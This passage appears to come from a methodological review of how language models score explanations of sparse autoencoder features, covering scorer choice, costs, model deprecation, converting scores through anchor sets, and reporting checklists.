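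Claude's higher simulation scores also seem more likely to reflect better measurement than inflation. On the same 100 features, they correlated more strongly with every other test than Llama 70B's simulation scores did: 0.38 versus 0.31 for detection, 0.21 versus 0.14 for embedding, and 0.10 versus 0.02 for surprisal. Llama also computed the detection scores, so any quirks in how it interprets explanations should have strengthened their correlation with its own simulation scores. But the differences are small for a sample of 100, and because they all involve the same features, one chance fluctuation could have produced all of them.

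Correcting a scorer's errors can raise a score only to the level that the explanation deserves. Once a scorer understands explanations as well as the intended users do, any further increase must come from guessing or from information that those users would miss. The simulators of 2023 had not reached that point. *RouterInterp* suggests that some recent scorers may have reached it on yes-or-no tasks. If so, the higher scores of an even stronger model might no longer come from correcting errors.

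### What evidence would settle it?

The most informative experiment would give people, a small scorer and a large scorer the same explanations and texts, and have all of them make the same predictions. If the large scorer gives higher scores, there are three likely reasons, which lead to different results:

| Result to check | Fewer errors | Better guessing | Wording that people can't decode |
|---|---|---|---|
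| Large scorer's score with shuffled explanations | Near chance | Above chance | Near chance |
| People's answers where the two scorers disagree | Mostly match the large scorer | No clear pattern | Often match the small scorer |
| Large scorer's score after people reword the explanations | About the same | About the same | Lower |

Only the texts on which the scorers disagree can show which one is closer to people's judgments. If the scorers disagreed on 150 of 1,000 texts and people sided with the larger one on 60% of those, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish that result from an even split. The people should also be the intended users, since web developers would side with the larger scorer on query parameters, while people who don't know the term might side with the smaller one.

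Researchers could use artificial features to test the ideal-reader standard without human labels. A program could define a feature that is active exactly when "stop" follows "won't" or "can't", and a researcher could write an explanation that states this rule in full. A perfect reader would score 1.00, so any lower score would be due to the scorer's errors.

Liu and colleagues may already have the data to check whether GPT-5.6-Sol or DeepSeek agrees more closely with the researchers' ratings. Both models judged explanations from the same experiment. If the explanations GPT-5.6-Sol judged include those for the 40 features the researchers rated, the check would take one calculation, though with 40 features it could detect only a large difference.

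## How can scores from different scorers be compared?

The most reliable way to compare scores from different scorers is to rescore all the explanations with one of those scorers, on the same test texts. If the old scorer is no longer available, researchers can estimate how its scores correspond to a new scorer's from a set of explanations that both have scored. The estimate is good only if the two scorers rank those explanations in a similar order.

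### Which scorers are in use?

No scorer has become the standard, and recent SAE papers differ widely. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models with scores from a version of detection, but they describe the scorer only as "a model". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had two open models score each other's explanations. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which released SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, lists reconstruction measures and a case study on refusals as its evaluation, but no explanation scores.

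| Source | Scorer | Test | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAEBench* | GPT-4o mini | Detection | Undated name |
| Puri and colleagues (FADE) | GPT-4o mini | Ratings from 0 to 2 | Dated, July 2024 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Fuzzing, detection, simulation | Open weights |
| Neuronpedia, stored runs | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fuzzing | Varies by run |
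| McDougall and colleagues | "A model" | Detection | Not given |
| *C$^{2}$R* | GPT-5-mini, rechecked with GPT-5 | Detection | Undated names |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Qwen2.5 32B, Mistral Small 24B | Detection | Open weights |

Even two scores with the same name on the same website may not be comparable. Neuronpedia's published settings for its fuzzing score don't specify which model is the scorer. They specify 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, but the GPT-2 runs that Chen examined have 20 activating and 5 non-activating texts. The settings also set the temperature to 0.7, which makes the scorer's answers partly random.

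### What happens when a hosted model changes?

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can withdraw it. OpenAI first marks a model as deprecated and later shuts it down, after which developers can no longer use it through the standard interface. According to *Deprecation notice*, a copy of an OpenAI email, several specialised versions of GPT-4o mini, including ones for audio and search, will be shut down on 23 July 2026. According to *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the August 2025 versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini will follow on 11 December 2026. Those are presumably the two judges in *C$^{2}$R*, which appeared only in June. If so, nobody will be able to rerun its scores through the standard interface after the shutdown.

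A provider can redirect an undated name such as "gpt-5-mini" to a newer model, and a scoring program will keep running without an error while its scores shift. *SAEBench* requires all its metrics to be deterministic and reproducible, but it identifies its judge only as "gpt4o-mini", so two SAEs tested a year apart could have had different judges. FADE uses a dated version, which prevents a silent change, but OpenAI can still withdraw it.

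An open model is a safer scorer for long-term comparisons because anyone can keep a copy of it. Its name alone doesn't fully specify it, though, since many researchers run compressed versions to save memory, as Puri and colleagues did with Llama 3.3 70B.

Like the scorer, a feature's explanation can change. In its *fall update*, Neuronpedia replaced many of its explanations for Gemma 2 features with new ones from an explainer designed for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores for the old explanations don't apply to the new ones, so anyone who wants to rescore an explanation later needs to save its text.

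### Why do researchers choose different scorers?

Cost is one reason. Paulo and colleagues estimated the following costs for scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, at the prices of the time:

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

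Claude costs about nine times as much as Llama for the first three tests. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated a similar gap, with 1.5 million GPT-2 features costing $1,300 to interpret with Llama and $8,500 with Claude.

Researchers could not actually run all-at-once simulation with Claude for $31,500, because the method needs token probabilities that leading closed models did not provide. They had to simulate one token at a time with such models, which cost more than 300 times as much as fuzzing with Llama. Open models are therefore better suited to simulation. Chen ran all-at-once simulation with Llama 3.1 8B on 11,590 texts in a little over two hours on a single GPU.

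Token probabilities are also useful in detection and fuzzing, because they indicate how certain the scorer is of each answer and so provide the graded ratings used to compute AUC. If only one of two scorers provides probabilities, a fair comparison uses yes-or-no answers from both.

Specialised scorers have since become cheaper. For the same number of texts, according to Chen, scoring 100,000 features with Jev costs $58 for detection and $2,222 for simulation with ten levels. Most comparisons involve far fewer features. Even at the older prices, scoring 1,000 features by fuzzing cost about $7 with Llama and $62 with Claude, so cost is rarely a good reason to use only one scorer.

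### One scorer, then a second

A scorer's general leniency cancels out when a comparison uses the same scorer, prompt, test texts, temperature and handling of invalid answers throughout. The results still can't be compared with scores in earlier papers. Using only one scorer also can't show whether that scorer gives one method higher scores because of how it words its explanations.

A second scorer, preferably one from another model family, can show whether rankings are consistent across scorers. *C$^{2}$R* used two judges from OpenAI and calculated the correlations between their scores separately for each SAE method. It concluded from these correlations that the rankings are consistent.

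Those correlations within each method can't show whether the methods stay in the same order. Suppose method A leads method B by 0.03 with the first judge. The second judge scores every feature of method A 0.05 lower and leaves method B's scores unchanged. B now leads by 0.02, but the shift doesn't change the correlation within either method. Comparing the methods' average scores with each judge checks the order directly.

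To compare explainers, each scorer should score every explainer's explanations, because a scorer may give higher scores to explanations from its own model family. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses half of this crossed design, in which Qwen scored Mistral's explanations and Mistral scored Qwen's. This rules out self-preference, but if Mistral's explanations scored higher, either they were better or Qwen could be the better scorer. The design suits the paper's actual comparison, between the features that matter most to the network and randomly chosen ones, because a difference that appears with both pairs of models is unlikely to come from the quirks of one pair.

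### Controls beside each score

A score is easier to interpret next to a control score obtained with shuffled explanations. On 50 GPT-2 features, Chen reports a detection score of 0.803 for Jev with the real explanations and 0.504 with shuffled ones. Without the control score, a reader couldn't tell whether Jev had used the explanations.

Chen recommends also reporting the best score that a simple rule can reach on the same items without using the explanation. In fuzzing on the same 50 features, Jev scored 0.797 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.790, while a rule that only counts the marked tokens scored 0.956. The agreement between these two very different scorers is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are good.

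Controls don't put two scorers on the same scale. A strict scorer and a lenient one may both fall to 0.5 with shuffled explanations and still give the real ones different scores. Subtracting the control score doesn't solve this either, since it can penalise a scorer that guesses well.

### Converting scores with an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed collection of explanations and test texts that both the old and the new scorer have scored. Testing organisations use a similar method to put two versions of an exam on one scale. The simplest conversion matches the averages and the spreads:

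$$x = m_{\text{old}} + \frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}}\,(y - m_{\text{new}})$$

Here $y$ is a score from the new scorer, $x$ is its equivalent on the old scale, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each scorer's scores on the anchor set. Suppose the anchors have a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.12 with the old scorer, and 0.70 and 0.10 with the new one. A new score of 0.75 is 0.05 above the new mean, or half a standard deviation. Half a standard deviation above the old mean is 0.82:

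$$x = 0.76 + \frac{0.12}{0.10}\,(0.75 - 0.70) = 0.82$$

After conversion, the new explanation scores 0.04 higher than the old one, even though its raw score of 0.75 is lower than the old score of 0.78.

The formula uses only means and standard deviations, so it gives the same result even if the two scorers give high scores to completely different anchors. The next table shows this with three invented anchors and two possible new scorers.

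| Anchor | Old scorer | New scorer, same order | New scorer, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Both new scorers have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so the same conversion applies to both. It changes A's 0.80 from the first scorer to 0.88, which equals A's old score, but it changes A's 0.60 from the second scorer to only 0.64.

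Real scorers fall in between, and their correlation on the anchors indicates how far to trust the conversion. If the correlation is 0.9, a converted score typically differs from the old scorer's own score by about 0.05. At 0.6, the typical error is about 0.11, hardly better than the 0.12 error from giving every explanation the old scorer's average score. Anyone who publishes converted scores should therefore include this correlation.

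Averages convert more accurately than single scores because many of the errors cancel. With 100 anchors and a correlation of 0.8, chance adds an error of only about 0.008 to a converted average near the middle of the scale. But the anchors must resemble the explanations being compared. If the new scorer is more lenient, it may raise the scores of narrow explanations and lower those of broad ones. A conversion based on narrow anchors would then be wrong for a method that writes broad explanations. Researchers can check for this by including anchors from every method and testing whether each method's anchors give roughly the same conversion.

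A straight line can also fail near the top of the scale. In the example, a new score of 0.95 would become 1.06, which is impossible for a detection score. Matching percentiles avoids this by converting a score at, say, the 90th percentile of the new scorer's anchor scores to the score at the 90th percentile of the old scorer's. This method needs more anchors than fitting a line, and it doesn't help when the two scorers rank the anchors differently.

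Researchers have to prepare the anchor set before the old scorer becomes unavailable. The set needs to include the explanations, texts, activations and the old scorer's answers, plus the marks in the texts if the test is fuzzing. Neuronpedia's stored runs omit these marks, so researchers can't be certain of giving a new scorer exactly the same fuzzing test.

### The Stability Check and the reporting checklist

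van der Ben and colleagues propose two tools for making scores more comparable across papers. The first, the Stability Check, tests whether scores survive a change that shouldn't matter:

1. Choose one factor, such as the random draw of activating texts, and run the evaluation several times, changing only that factor.
2. Calculate the intraclass correlation (ICC). The pass mark is 0.5.
3. Compare the lists of highest-scoring features from each pair of runs. The overlap should be at least twice what chance would produce.

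They recommend redrawing the texts by default because this factor takes the fewest resources to vary and often reduces reliability the most. None of their four metrics reached an ICC of 0.5 under this test on either network. They describe passing the test as necessary for a reliable comparison, but not as proof that the scores measure interpretability.

The pass mark for overlap is low. With 250 features and lists of ten, two runs pass if they share a single feature, which is about 2.6 times the overlap expected by chance. Two random lists would share at least one feature about a third of the time.

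Researchers could run the same check with the scorer as the factor. They should then report a rank correlation beside the ICC, because the ICC also falls when a second scorer lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged.

The second tool, the Minimum Reporting Checklist, has five fields:

- **Corpus:** the name, size and subject matter of the text collection.
- **Sampling:** the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them.
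- **Draws:** the number of independent draws.
- **Explainer:** the model's name and version.
- **Stability:** at least one of the two measures in the Stability Check.

The checklist covers only the factors that van der Ben and colleagues varied, so it has no field for the scorer. Researchers could therefore complete the checklist and still describe their scorer only as "a model". A sixth field could give the scorer's name and dated version (or the exact weights, including any compression), the prompt, the temperature, how the program turns answers into scores, and the score with shuffled explanations.
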